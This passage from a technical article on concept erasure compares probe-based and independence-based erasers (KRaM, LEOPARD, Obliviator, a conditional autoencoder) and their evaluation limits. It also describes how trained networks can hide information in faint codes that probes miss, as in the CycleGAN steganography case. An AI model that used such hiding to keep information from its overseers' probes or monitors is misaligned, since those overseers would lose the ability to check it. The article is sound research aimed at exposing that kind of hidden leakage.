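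The even-odd pattern is easy to spot, but encryption produces one that nobody can feasibly find. A word vector of 300 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, is a string of 9,600 bits. Suppose the eraser encrypts this string with a fixed secret key, using a cipher that gives every string a different encrypted version. If the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from that of a table that matches strings one-to-one at random. With a random table, a probe would learn nothing useful about new words from labeled examples. Any feasible probe that did noticeably better than chance on new words would therefore break the cipher. Yet the encryption is invertible, so the encrypted vector keeps all the information about gender.

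*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that, for two equally common groups, group membership has zero mutual information with the data if the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best of all possible functions, is right only half of the time. For the encrypted words, this classifier decrypts the vector and then applies the old linear probe. A large enough perceptron could do the same with the key built into its weights. Guardedness therefore fails against the family of all such perceptrons, although training would never find the one that works.

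Encrypting the whole vector would also make it useless for other purposes, which a test of utility would detect. A subtler eraser could split the vector into a gender bit and a remainder that is independent of gender. It would release the remainder unchanged, along with the gender bit, either flipped or left alone according to a keyed pseudorandom function of the remainder. As long as no two people share the same remainder, feasible probes can recover no information about gender. The remainder is as useful as before, and anyone with the key can recover the original vector.

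### Why training can favour hiding

An eraser can defeat its training probe equally well by hiding a concept or removing it, but the rest of its training objective often favours hiding. That part typically rewards the eraser for staying close to the original vector, reconstructing it or predicting a task label. If the concept is gender, for example, keeping it can help with all of these, because gender is part of what a decoder has to reconstruct and helps to predict a profession in which most people are women.

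Very small changes to a representation can encode a concept. Suppose an eraser deletes the direction that reveals gender, but first encodes gender in another coordinate, which was unrelated to gender and has standard deviation 1. It rounds that coordinate to two decimal places and adds 0.001 for women. This changes the coordinate by at most 0.006. A linear probe that uses the coordinate is right about 50.02% of the time, while a probe that reads the third decimal is always right. A penalty on large weights would rule out most functions that react so sharply to a tiny change, and short training would probably not find them either.

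An eraser benefits from hiding a concept in a code only if another part of the system can decode it. This is more likely when a decoder or task classifier is trained together with the eraser, because the two can develop the code jointly. A probe trained afterwards has to learn the code without this joint training.

### The hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps

In the classic demonstration, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a system to translate between aerial photographs and maps without matched examples. They used about 1,000 images of each kind and trained for 500 epochs. One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks, the discriminators, are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while $F$ and $G$ are trained to produce images that the discriminators classify as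 real. A cycle loss also penalizes differences between $G(F(x))$ and the original photograph $x$.

These demands conflict because a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the system almost perfectly reconstructed photographs outside its training set. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey on the intermediate map. When the researchers amplified the local contrast of the generated maps, they found fine variation in areas that had appeared empty.

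They then added noise to the maps to find out where the information was. Fine-grained noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is invisible to the eye, disrupted the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies gradually across the image, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible map.

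The second network, $G$, helped make this possible by learning to decode fainter signals as $F$ learned to encode them. Chu and colleagues could make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map, and the signal they needed became weaker as training went on.

A discriminator corresponds roughly to the training probe in adversarial erasure, and the cycle loss to the reward for preserving information. The match is imperfect because many erasers have no partner like $G$, which weakens the incentive to hide information. But in both settings, ordinary gradient training can find a code of this kind when the loss rewards it. The paper warns that losses involving chains of networks need care for this reason.

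As a possible remedy, the paper suggests giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that $F$ no longer has to hide them in the image. Similarly, the decoder in the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues receives the concept label as a separate input, so keeping gender in the edited vector does not improve reconstruction. In the example with 1,000 people, the decoder could recover everyone's original number from the shared number and the person's gender.

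### Perceptrons at chance and a narrow kernel at 80%

An appendix to the Obliviator paper gives the clearest later evidence from representations. Akbari and colleagues trained an encoder with four hidden layers of 256 units in a single run. The loss used a kernel to measure the encoder's dependence on the concept, and also rewarded the encoder for keeping information about the original vector. They left out the rest of their method, which trains a series of encoders and refines the vectors between them.

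The researchers' perceptron probes, with two hidden layers of 128 units, scored at chance on the encoder's output. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, gamma 10 and $C = 10$ scored about 80% on the same output. The researchers then passed the vectors through their kernel refinement step, which reduced the number of dimensions, and trained the perceptrons again. The perceptrons then did about as well as the SVM. The researchers conclude that the concept had been present in the encoder's output and that the perceptrons had failed mainly because they were hard to train.

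The refinement step computes its output from the encoder's vectors without using each person's label, so by the data-processing inequality, any information about the concept that the perceptrons found afterwards was already in those vectors. The step is designed to make the concept harder to recover. It keeps only functions of the vectors that have no covariance with the concept, which for a binary concept means removing the direction in which the groups' average kernel features differ. A linear probe on the refined features should therefore fail on the data used to fit the step, yet the perceptrons improved.

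The SVM may have succeeded first partly because its training problem is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution for the chosen settings. It also starts with a suitable set of features. With gamma at 10, similarity falls to 37% at a distance of 0.32, so the SVM can separate many small patches of women's and men's vectors by giving weight to the training examples in each patch. A perceptron has to build these boundaries from its hidden units by gradient descent. If the patches are small and interleaved, as in the even-odd example, moving any one boundary slightly barely improves the classification, which gives gradient descent almost no guidance.

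The width of the eraser's kernel may explain how such patches arose. Akbari and colleagues set it by the median distance between vectors. For vectors of length 1 that are mostly at right angles to each other, this rule gives a gamma of 0.25, which is 40 times smaller than the SVM's and makes the kernel wider. An encoder can reduce the dependence that a wide kernel measures by breaking up the groups at a finer scale. Akbari and colleagues warn that an encoder trained for too long before erasure begins may learn representations too complex for smooth functions to constrain, and that detecting the remaining dependence may then require less smooth functions.

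The diagnostic shows that the information is present, but it does not fully establish whether the perceptron failed because it was hard to train or because it was too small. The refinement step is nonlinear, so together with the perceptron it forms a larger network than the perceptron alone. Perhaps no perceptron with two layers of 128 units could have reached 80% on the unrefined vectors. Training a much larger perceptron on them would have helped settle this. The paper also describes the result only briefly, with a rounded accuracy for the SVM and no exact figures for the perceptrons.

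Akbari and colleagues now report the highest accuracy among ten probes (seven Gaussian SVMs with different settings and three perceptrons with different starting weights). They also check whether a perceptron with five hidden layers can fit the labels of its training data. With the full method, even its training accuracy fell almost to chance, which they take as stronger evidence that the groups overlap. But their earlier result is a reason for caution, because a perceptron that is hard to train may fail to fit its training data for the same reason it fails on new data.

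### Whether the 2022 edit could be undone

The pre-image network from the 2022 kernel experiment may also have been nearly invertible. Its skip connection gives the edited vector the form $f(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the change that the network learns. Suppose that for any two different word vectors $x$ and $x'$, the distance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ is smaller than the distance between $x$ and $x'$. If the edit mapped both words to the same vector, then $x - x' = g(x') - g(x)$, so the two distances would be equal, which contradicts the assumption. The edit therefore maps different words to different vectors, so it is invertible.

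Ravfogel and colleagues do not report how sharply $g$ varies. They found that the words' neighbours and similarity scores hardly changed, which suggests that the network moved most words only a little. But small changes can still vary sharply, as the code in the third decimal place does when it jumps from one value to another.

For a fixed list of words, the concept stays recoverable under a weaker condition. If the network moves every word's vector by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, all the words remain distinct, and each edited vector is still closest to its own original. Anyone with the original GloVe vectors could then match each edited vector to its original and apply the old linear probe to that.

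The training objective puts some pressure in the other direction. Its two terms are

$$\lVert P\tilde\Phi(x) - \tilde\Phi(f(x)) \rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert (I-P)\tilde\Phi(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises any mismatch between the new vector's features and the edited ones, and the second penalises whatever remains along the deleted direction $w$. If the second term reached zero everywhere, every edited vector would satisfy $w^\top \tilde\Phi(f(x)) = 0$. One equation on 300 numbers normally leaves a surface of 299 dimensions, and a continuous map from the full space onto such a surface must send some different vectors to the same point. The edit would then not be invertible on the whole space, though it could still give all 15,000 words different vectors.

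This objective contains no probe or gender labels, which influence it only through the deleted direction. Training therefore did not directly reward the network for creating a new code for gender. More likely, the network left gender in parts of the vectors that barely affect the kernel features. The MLP's 97% accuracy is consistent with both explanations. One way to test invertibility would be to train a second network to reconstruct the original vectors from the edited ones, then apply the old linear probe to the reconstructions. The paper does not report such a test.

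### Erasers that are non-invertible by design

Saillenfest and Lemberger argue that an eraser should be non-invertible by design because erasing a concept is inherently non-invertible. They criticise two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, for using invertible functions that become only nearly non-invertible during training. Their eraser is an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

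Nearly non-invertible functions can hide a concept without removing it, so the criticism of them is reasonable. Suppose an invertible eraser shrinks a gender coordinate from 1 and −1 to 0.001 and −0.001. A probe can multiply it by 1,000 and recover gender for everyone. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the shrunken coordinate reduces the best probe's accuracy to 54%. That protection comes mostly from the noise, which an eraser that only shrinks the signal does not add.

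An edit must be non-invertible to remove gender completely, because an invertible edit preserves all the information about it. But a non-invertible edit can still leave gender intact. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) proves that an encoder which maps several inputs to one output must lose information about its input, but the result does not determine which information is lost. For example, there are two ways to merge the original numbers from 1 to 1,000 into pairs that each discard exactly one bit about who the person is. Merging woman 1 with man 501, woman 2 with man 502 and so on removes gender completely, while merging 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on leaves it perfectly readable, because both people in each pair have the same gender.

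A projection has the same weakness when the remaining directions still encode the concept. LEACE and R-LACE also delete directions, yet nonlinear probes recovered gender after both. Deleting one direction makes two word vectors identical only if they differ along that direction alone, so a projection that is non-invertible on the whole space may still map each word to a different vector.

Saillenfest and Lemberger choose the directions by relying on the linear bias subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept lies in one subspace. Concentric rings violate this hypothesis. Suppose women's vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 and men's on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. After projection onto any line, women's values lie between −1 and 1, while two thirds of the men's lie outside that range. Guessing "man" for values outside the range and "woman" for the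 rest is right 83% of the time. To hide gender completely, a projection must delete both dimensions. A nonlinear eraser could instead rescale every vector to length 1, which removes gender and keeps the angle.

Unlike a flexible network, a projection cannot encode information from a deleted direction in the directions it keeps, because the kept part of the vector doesn't depend on the deleted part. This prevents the kind of hiding found in CycleGAN, but the eraser's designer still has to find every direction, and every combination of directions, that reveals the concept.

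Some of those directions may be the ones users most want to keep, since a vector that reveals someone's profession also reveals something about their gender. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* about any task-relevant feature that is more common in one group. A projection can only keep or delete such a direction.

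## Erasers that aim at independence

If the edited vectors of women and men follow the same distribution, every probe fails, so the eraser's designer doesn't have to specify a probe family in advance. Several methods published since 2023 aim at this condition or something close to it. Designers can't verify that the condition holds, because they see only a sample of vectors, not the underlying distributions. Each method instead trains the eraser to improve a number, computed from the sample, that should reflect how much the groups overlap. Protection against unfamiliar probes then depends on how closely that number reflects independence and how much training improves it.

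### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The most common choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and others introduced in 2005. It uses two kernels, $\kappa$ on the edited vectors, with features $\Phi$, and $\ell$ on the concept labels, with features $\Psi$. Imagine a table that lists the covariance of every feature of the vector with every feature of the label. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

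$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\Psi(Z)-\mathbb{E}\Psi(Z)) \otimes (\Phi(r(X))-\mathbb{E}\Phi(r(X)))\big] \Big\rVert_{\mathrm{HS}}^2 .$$

If both kernels are characteristic, this is zero exactly when the edited vector and the concept are independent. For a sample of $n$ vectors, let $K$ and $L$ be the matrices of kernel values among the vectors and among the labels. The usual estimate is

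$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

where multiplying by $H$ subtracts the averages. Take the four points of the XOR pattern, and let $\ell$ be 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise. With a linear kernel on the vectors the estimate is 0, and with a Gaussian kernel with gamma $1/4$ it is 0.05. The estimate is biased upwards, so it tends to be above zero even for independent data, and a positive value alone doesn't prove dependence.

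For a binary concept, HSIC is the squared MMD between the two groups multiplied by a constant, which is $1/8$ for the label kernel above and groups of equal size. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore have the same objective for gender as methods that minimise MMD. They differ in which edits they allow and how they protect other information.

An eraser can lower HSIC without removing any information. Simai and colleagues prove that if a vector shrinks towards zero while the Gaussian kernel's width stays fixed, HSIC also goes to zero, even though the shrinking is invertible. Their method and that of Akbari and colleagues prevent this by scaling every edited vector to length 1 before computing HSIC.

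Another difficulty is the amount of computation, because $K$ has $n^2$ entries. Both groups therefore replace the exact kernel with random Fourier features, which are cosines of the vector at randomly drawn frequencies. As with the Nyström features in the 2022 experiment, there are finitely many of them, so a value of zero no longer guarantees independence. The approximation seems to do little harm in practice. When Simai and colleagues trained with the exact kernel, the difference between task accuracy and concept accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points at matched batch sizes.

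### KRaM and density matching

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, took an earlier route to overlapping groups. Their method, KRaM, measures the volume that a set of vectors occupies by the number of bits needed to encode them to within an error $\epsilon$. If the rows of $V$ are the $n$ edited vectors, each with $d$ coordinates, and $K_{ij}$ is 1 for two people with the same label and 0 otherwise, a neural network learns to maximise

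$$R(V \mid K) - \lambda\,\lvert R(V) - b\rvert, \qquad R(V \mid K) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\, VV^\top \odot K\Big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $R(V)$ is the same expression without $K$, and $b$ is the volume of the original vectors. The first term spreads out the vectors within each group, and the second keeps the total volume roughly constant, so the groups have to expand into each other's space.

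This objective doesn't measure independence. Both terms depend only on squares and products within a group, so reversing the sign of every man's edited vector changes neither. But if every edited vector had a positive first coordinate before the reversal, a linear probe could separate the groups perfectly after it. A good score is therefore no evidence that the groups overlap.

Saillenfest and Lemberger compare the groups' distributions themselves. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection $P = UU^\top$, where the $k$ columns of $U$ span the directions it keeps. It minimises

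$$\beta\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2 .$$

The first term keeps the columns nearly perpendicular and close to length 1. The second is the squared MMD between the groups after projection, computed with a sum of five Gaussian kernels whose widths range from one eighth of the average distance between vectors to twice that distance. After training, the method replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest exact projection. Because a projection can only keep or delete directions, $k$ sets the strength of the erasure.

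In practice, LEOPARD had difficulty removing a strong linear signal, even though matching distributions should also equalise the group means. To address this, a cascaded version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE before it learns the projection. On GloVe vectors, a probe recovered gender with 57.3% accuracy after the plain version with 75 directions left, and with 51.8% accuracy after the cascaded version with 125 directions left.

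The comparison covers GloVe word vectors, BERT vectors of the biographies, and DIAL, a set of tweets labeled by sentiment and by dialect, which serves as a proxy for race. The probes were perceptrons from the scikit-learn library. FaRM is an earlier volume-based method. The word similarity column gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Words: gender | Word similarity | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: race | Tweets: sentiment |
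|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100.0% | 0.70 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.64 | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| Chance | 50.0% | – | 53.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | – |

In the table, LEOPARD keeps 125 directions for the words, 150 for the biographies and 15 for the tweets. Keeping only 50 for the biographies lowers gender accuracy to 54.1%, but it also lowers profession accuracy. LEOPARD does best on the words and worst on the tweets, where it leaves more information about race and less about sentiment than the two neural-network erasers do. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear edits, which must delete a large subspace to remove a concept encoded nonlinearly.

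### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues let the eraser be nonlinear and minimise HSIC in rounds. Each round of their method, Obliviator, has two steps:

1. A small network $r$ with one hidden layer learns to reduce HSIC with the concept while keeping HSIC high with the original vectors $X$, with the vectors $X_i$ that entered this round and, if available, with the task labels $Y$. With $K_r$ for the kernel matrix of the network's output, it minimises

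$$\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}\big(K_{r}\,H\,(K_Z - \tau_1 K_X - \tau_2 K_{X_i} - \tau_3 K_Y)\,H\big).$$

2. An eigenvalue problem finds functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the concept and as much as possible with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The method is called supervised when it uses task labels and unsupervised when it doesn't. The supervised version still includes $X$ and $X_i$ in the loss, because HSIC adds many separate dependencies into one number and training tends to lose the weak ones. Information that is only weakly reflected in the task labels may be easier to detect in the vectors.

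The rounds matter because training a single network on the first step's loss, with one or four hidden layers, did not bring accuracy on gender and profession down to chance. Accuracy fell at first and then oscillated. Obliviator reached chance or close to it on the biographies and on both tweet tasks, sentiment and mentions. The best earlier method stayed 8 to 12 points above chance on unmodified BERT vectors, and 12 to 14 points above after BERT was trained further on the task.

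Most of the running time goes to removing the last few points of gender accuracy. On unmodified BERT vectors of the biographies, unsupervised Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% and 483 seconds to reach chance, with 324 of those seconds spent below 60%. When BERT had first been trained to predict professions, reaching chance took 4,364 seconds, 4,226 of them below 63%.

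### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues object to the way Obliviator preserves information. Maximising HSIC with the original vectors isn't the same as maximising mutual information, as the shrinking example shows, and it favours whatever features the kernel happens to emphasise. They use reconstruction instead. An encoder $r$ compresses the vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the vector from the code and the concept label. Training minimises

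$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - d(r(X), Z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r(X), Z).$$

Both networks have two layers and train together, without rounds or an adversary. The code is the erased representation. Unlike LEOPARD's output, it is not in the original space, so a model that takes BERT vectors as input cannot use it directly.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal case with discrete variables. It assumes that each vector arises as $X = f(U, Z)$, where $U$ stands for everything other than the concept, $U$ is independent of $Z$, and $f$ never produces the same vector from two different pairs. If the decoder then reconstructs every vector exactly and the code is independent of the concept, the theorem gives

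$$I(r(X); X) = H(X \mid Z) = H(U),$$

and no other deterministic code that is independent of $Z$ keeps more information about $X$.

The proof is short. The code depends on the vector alone, so adding the label to the vector reveals nothing further about the code:

$$I(r(X);X) = I(r(X); X, Z) = I(r(X);Z) + H(X\mid Z) - H(X \mid r(X), Z).$$

Independence makes $I(r(X);Z)$ zero, and exact reconstruction makes the last term zero.

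The theorem shows how much other information can survive if independence holds. It assumes independence, so it doesn't show that the method erases the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already derived the same upper limit, $H(X \mid Z)$, and the same condition for reaching it, which is that the edited vector and the label together identify the original. Simai and colleagues add the link between this limit and an objective that a network can train on.

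The assumption about $U$ makes it possible to meet both premises at once. Suppose women have two possible vectors, each with probability $1/2$, and men have three, each with probability $1/3$. A deterministic eraser has to map every copy of a vector to the same edited vector. Any set of edited vectors then has probability 0, $1/2$ or 1 among women and 0, $1/3$, $2/3$ or 1 among men. These match only at 0 and 1, so the eraser has to merge all five vectors into one, losing all the information they carried.

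A random eraser with four outputs, A to D, could do much better. It could send the women's first vector to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3, and their second vector to D with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3. It would send the men's first vector to A, their second to B or C with equal probability, and their third to D. Both groups would then reach each output equally often, and anyone who knew the output and the gender could recover the original vector. *Fundamental Limits* builds its erasers from pairings of this kind. Under the assumption $X = f(U, Z)$, the two groups are relabeled copies of the same distribution, so a deterministic code is enough.

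The paper bounds the error in the recovered $U$ when training is imperfect. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, and recovering $U$ from the vector magnifies errors by a factor of at most $L$, then the average squared error in the recovered $U$ is at most $L^2\varepsilon$. The bound holds whether or not the code is independent of the concept, so an autoencoder that copied the vector unchanged would satisfy it without erasing anything. The paper gives no corresponding bound on leakage when independence is only approximate, and it states that its guarantees do not cover what finite training achieves.

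The evidence for erasure is therefore empirical. The main probes were perceptrons with five hidden layers. The table compares profession accuracy on the biographies at roughly equal gender accuracy, and its last column covers both versions of Obliviator.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
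| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserves more information about profession in every case, without using profession labels. The figures come from the seed with the best trade-off out of five, which probably overstates the performance of all the methods somewhat. The LLaMA comparison concerns partial erasure, because the erased concept is still recoverable at about 9 points above chance.

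### Tests with unfamiliar probes

None of these erasers trains against a perceptron, so every perceptron test measures whether the erasure transfers to a probe not used in training. The result depends heavily on the perceptron. After KRaM, the scikit-learn perceptrons in Saillenfest and Lemberger's comparison predicted gender in the biographies 2.9 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues used the best of ten stronger probes, which scored at least about 8 points above chance after every earlier method, including KRaM. The two teams trained KRaM separately, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

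The Obliviator paper used the more varied set of probes. Besides its ten main probes, it tested deeper perceptrons and random forests, which combine many decision trees and resemble neither kernels nor neural networks. These additional probes recovered less of the concept than the main ones did. However, the erasure ran until the main probes came close to chance, so their final scores partly reflect the stopping rule. In the MANCE comparison, Obliviator still left gender information recoverable.

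Simai and colleagues tested their codes with three more probes. One, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), labels a vector according to the labels of the nearest training vectors. The table gives each probe's distance from chance in percentage points.

| Probe | Biographies, gender | Tweets (mentions), race | Tweets (sentiment), race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, four layers | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian SVM | 0.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
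| kNN | 3.1 | 7.2 | −0.7 |

On the mention task, kNN detected more than twice as much leakage as the perceptron, so testing with perceptrons alone would have made the erasure look considerably more effective than it was. The gaps are still far smaller than those the MLP detected after the 2022 kernel erasers were applied.

The paper also tests independence without a probe. It computes HSIC between codes and race labels on held-out tweets, shuffles the labels 500 times, and rejects independence if the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones. It repeats this test on 20 separate subsamples and, if the codes were independent of race, should reject independence in about one of them.

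| Task | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | BERT, unedited | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention | Autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | BERT, unedited | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment | Autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the codes were independent of race, ten or more rejections would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials. The codes therefore still depend on race, and the theorem's premise fails on the paper's own data. Simai and colleagues stress that detecting the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples. This is a real improvement, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67, but an attacker may well have that many samples. The paper reports no independence test for the biographies, where it makes its main claim.

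For the biographies, the other methods' fairness results can serve as a check on independence, although they were not designed as a probe. If the edited vectors were independent of gender, any profession classifier that used them would predict each profession equally often for women and men. Saillenfest and Lemberger report the sum of the differences between women and men over the 28 professions. Akbari and colleagues report the average, which, multiplied by 28, gives the same total of 0.57 before erasure.

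If the sum is $D$, someone who sees only the predicted profession can guess gender with a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + D/4$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, so chance is 50%.

| BERT vectors | Sum of differences | Balanced accuracy from the predicted profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.57 | 64% |
| FaRM | 0.33 | 58% |
| KRaM | 0.28 | 57% |
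| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 directions | 0.29 | 57% |
| Obliviator | 0.41 | 60% |

The gender probe scored 54.1% on the LEOPARD vectors, barely above chance. Yet the output of a classifier trained for another purpose still carries a clear gender signal. Both results can hold because a probe can score near chance even when weak evidence of gender remains. Obliviator's figure is surprisingly high for vectors that are supposed to be nearly independent of gender, although it may come from a point on the curve before erasure was complete. On the tweets in the mention task, where the classifier predicts something much less related to the concept, Obliviator reduced the average difference from 0.219 to 0.006.

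### The price of independence

Because profession and gender overlap, no eraser can keep all the information about one and none about the other. *Fundamental Limits* describes the general trade-off. It assumes a finite set of vectors, each of which occurs with only one value of the concept, as in a list of words labeled male or female. Let $u$ be the number of bits that the edited vector keeps about the original, and $\epsilon(u)$ the smallest possible leakage about the concept, also in bits. Using results by Calmon and others from 2017, the paper gives

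$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X\mid Z)\} \;\le\; \epsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(X;Z)}{H(X)} .$$

For the 1,000 numbered people from the earlier example, $H(X)$ is 9.97 bits and $H(X \mid Z)$ is 8.97. An eraser can keep up to 8.97 bits without leaking anything about gender, and pairing each woman with one man achieves this. An eraser that keeps 9.5 bits leaks at least 0.53 bits about gender.

By this measure, perfect erasure of a binary concept is cheap, since it costs at most one bit. The measure counts all bits equally, however, and users care about particular ones. The same reasoning applied to a task label $Y$ gives

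$$I(r(X);Y) \le H(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z)$$

for any edited vector that is independent of the concept. Whatever the task label and the concept share has to go, and for a task with only a few bits in total this can be a large part.

Akbari and colleagues varied this overlap in an experiment on tweets, using vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. In the 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Suppose half the tweets are happy and half are sad. Then 80% of the African-American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English tweets. If the vectors are independent of dialect, a classifier must label the same share of each group happy. If that share is half, it mislabels at least 30% of each group. No other share gives a lower overall error, so accuracy cannot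 exceed 70%. The table gives this ceiling for each split, along with the sentiment accuracy that unsupervised Obliviator retained as accuracy at predicting race fell.

| Split | Ceiling under independence | No erasure | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
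| 80% | 70% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point when there is no correlation, but by almost 15 points in the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases their estimate of HSIC. But if the test tweets have the same skew, even a perfect estimate could not prevent some loss, because the correlation lowers the ceiling. The results are also well below the ceilings, partly because the ceilings are calculated for vectors that reveal sentiment perfectly, which these did not do even before erasure.

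Simai and colleagues studied the same problem in a simulation where they controlled the dependence. They drew three independent normal variables $U_0$, $U_1$ and $U_2$, computed the score $\alpha U_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and divided the scores into four equal groups that served as the concept. The concept is independent of $U_0$ at $\alpha = 0$ and determined by it at $\alpha = 1$. They used a fixed random network to turn the variables and the concept into vectors of 16 numbers, and trained a new autoencoder for each of nine values of $\alpha$.

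A perceptron stayed at chance on the concept for every $\alpha$, while $U_1$ and $U_2$ remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only information about $U_0$ was lost. The code kept most of that information up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and progressively less after that. Some of this loss is unavoidable. At $\alpha = 1$, a code that is independent of the concept can reveal where $U_0$ lies within its quarter of the distribution but not which quarter it is in, and can explain at most about 11% of the variance of $U_0$. The simulation suggests that the method removes roughly the right information when its assumption fails, at least for 16-dimensional data in which a single variable carries the overlap.

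Real concepts overlap with other content in less tidy ways. In the same paper, an autoencoder learned to separate toxicity from the rest of the vectors that Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, computes for a prompt. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, so any eraser that preserves the topic leaves toxicity at least that predictable. After the autoencoder converted the vectors to non-toxic ones, new probes still recovered the original toxicity with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8%. The topic can account for most of the remaining accuracy above chance, but not all.

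Akbari and colleagues are more optimistic about how much profession accuracy must be lost. With profession labels available, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance on DeepSeek's vectors of the biographies, with only a mild loss in profession accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. A better model can separate gender from profession more cleanly, so that erasing gender removes less information about profession. But the link between the two labels is a property of the biographies, and it limits every model. Simai and colleagues' comparison also makes the DeepSeek result look less secure. When Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to 57% on DeepSeek's vectors, profession accuracy was at most about 70%, compared with about 85% before erasure.

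## What a probe at chance level shows

Suppose a new perceptron, trained on edited vectors of biographies, guesses gender correctly 50% of the time on data with equal numbers of women and men. This result supports only the first claim in the table, but people use results like it to support all four.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This probe failed | One fitted classifier does no better than a constant guess on new people | Its accuracy on a large test set that played no part in training or selection |
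| The vectors are guarded against this family | No classifier of that type does better | A proof, such as the LEACE theorem, or a thorough search through the family |
| The vectors are independent of the concept | No function of any kind does better | An upper limit on the difference between the groups' distributions |
| The model no longer uses the concept | The concept no longer affects the model's output | Tests of the model's behaviour, plus checks on what the edit removed and what it damaged |

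If the vectors are independent of the concept, they are guarded against every family of probes. If they are guarded against a family, every probe in that family fails, apart from sampling error. Neither implication works in reverse. Whether the model uses the concept is a separate question, because its vectors can contain information that any probe could read but the model doesn't use.

### Usable information

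The idea of protection relative to a family builds on work by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who proposed *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure how much a vector helps the best probe in a family $\mathcal{V}$ to predict the concept:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(r(X) \to Z) \;=\; \inf_{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log b(Z)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z \mid r(X))\big].$$

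Under cross-entropy loss, the two terms are the two sides of the guardedness condition, so guardedness against $\mathcal{V}$ means zero usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the share of variance explained, up to a scaling factor.

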